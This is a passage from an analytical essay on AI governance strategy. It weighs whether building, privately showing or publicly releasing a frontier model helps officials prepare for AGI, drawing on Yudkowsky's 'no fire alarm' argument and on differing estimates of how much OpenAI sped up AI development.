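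Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups didn't report it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

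Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm bell, yet people leave when the bell rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will laugh at them. He expects no such alarm for AGI. He thinks people will wait for a certainty that never comes. In a passage that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reproduced, he predicted that they would "Not act until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

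Past AI milestones fit this fairly well. The online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once expected to show that AGI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI systems have now done all of these, but none led to general agreement that AGI was close.

A demonstration can succeed without convincing everyone. After Mythos, for example, Trump signed an order even though David Sacks remained unconvinced. For p to be reasonably high, enough of the right officials have to act, and they only have to agree about the immediate danger. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a voluntary scheme for testing hacking skills falls far short of adequate rules for AGI. If success requires such rules, p should be much lower than the Mythos episode suggests.

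His explanation also suggests a way to raise p with less speed-up. If officials hold back because they fear looking foolish, they need to see other officials taking the risk seriously, and a more powerful model may not help much with that. ControlAI's campaign in Britain, for instance, got easier as more parliamentarians signed.

### Building, showing and releasing

Evaluating each step separately makes the choice clearer. The table again uses invented numbers, with G at 24 months. The steps add up to the earlier example, where p is 0.3 and A is 12.

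| Step | Extra acceleration | Chance that officials act | Change in preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 4 months | Stays at 0 | −4.0 months |
| Showing it to officials privately | 1 month | Rises from 0 to 0.2 | +3.8 months |
| Releasing it to the public | 7 months | Rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | −4.6 months |
| All three | 12 months | 0.3 | −4.8 months |

If the developer was going to build the model anyway, the four months lost by building it would be lost regardless, and a private showing gains 3.8 months. If the developer builds the model only to show it to officials, the net loss is 0.2 months. Releasing the model after the showing is much worse, because it gives rivals and investors far more information but makes officials only a little more likely to act.

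The result for release depends heavily on that last assumption. A public release would gain 2.6 months if it raised p to 0.6. ChatGPT did get far more attention from governments than any earlier private briefing. The case for showing officials an existing model depends less on the assumed numbers. Even if G were only six months, a private showing would still gain 0.2 months, while a release would lose 6.4.

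Christiano's assessment of publishing information about existing models is more optimistic than the one in the table. He put the benefits of sharing what these models can and can't do at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, though he called that ratio a wild guess. He argued that people outside the field learn the most from such information, while those pushing AI forward already know most of it. The ratio doesn't include the cost of building anything.

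The dispute about OpenAI is mainly about A. With G at 24 months, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the result by 9.6 months, but estimates of A range from weeks to years. In early 2023, Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. A critic who blamed ChatGPT for an arms race between Google and Microsoft guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Rethink Priorities' estimate of six months covers GPT-3 and the scaling laws, and Ellen's estimate of a few years covers OpenAI's whole existence.

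These people are partly answering different questions, since someone could believe both that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI development by a month and that founding OpenAI sped it up by three years. Even allowing for that, they would disagree about what Google and DeepMind would have done without OpenAI, which nobody can test.

For a frontier model built today, there is probably less uncertainty about how much a demonstration would speed up AI development, because several companies are already committed to scaling. The demonstration would probably also give officials less extra warning, since another company will soon have something similar to show. What officials do with a few months' notice therefore matters more than it did for GPT-3.
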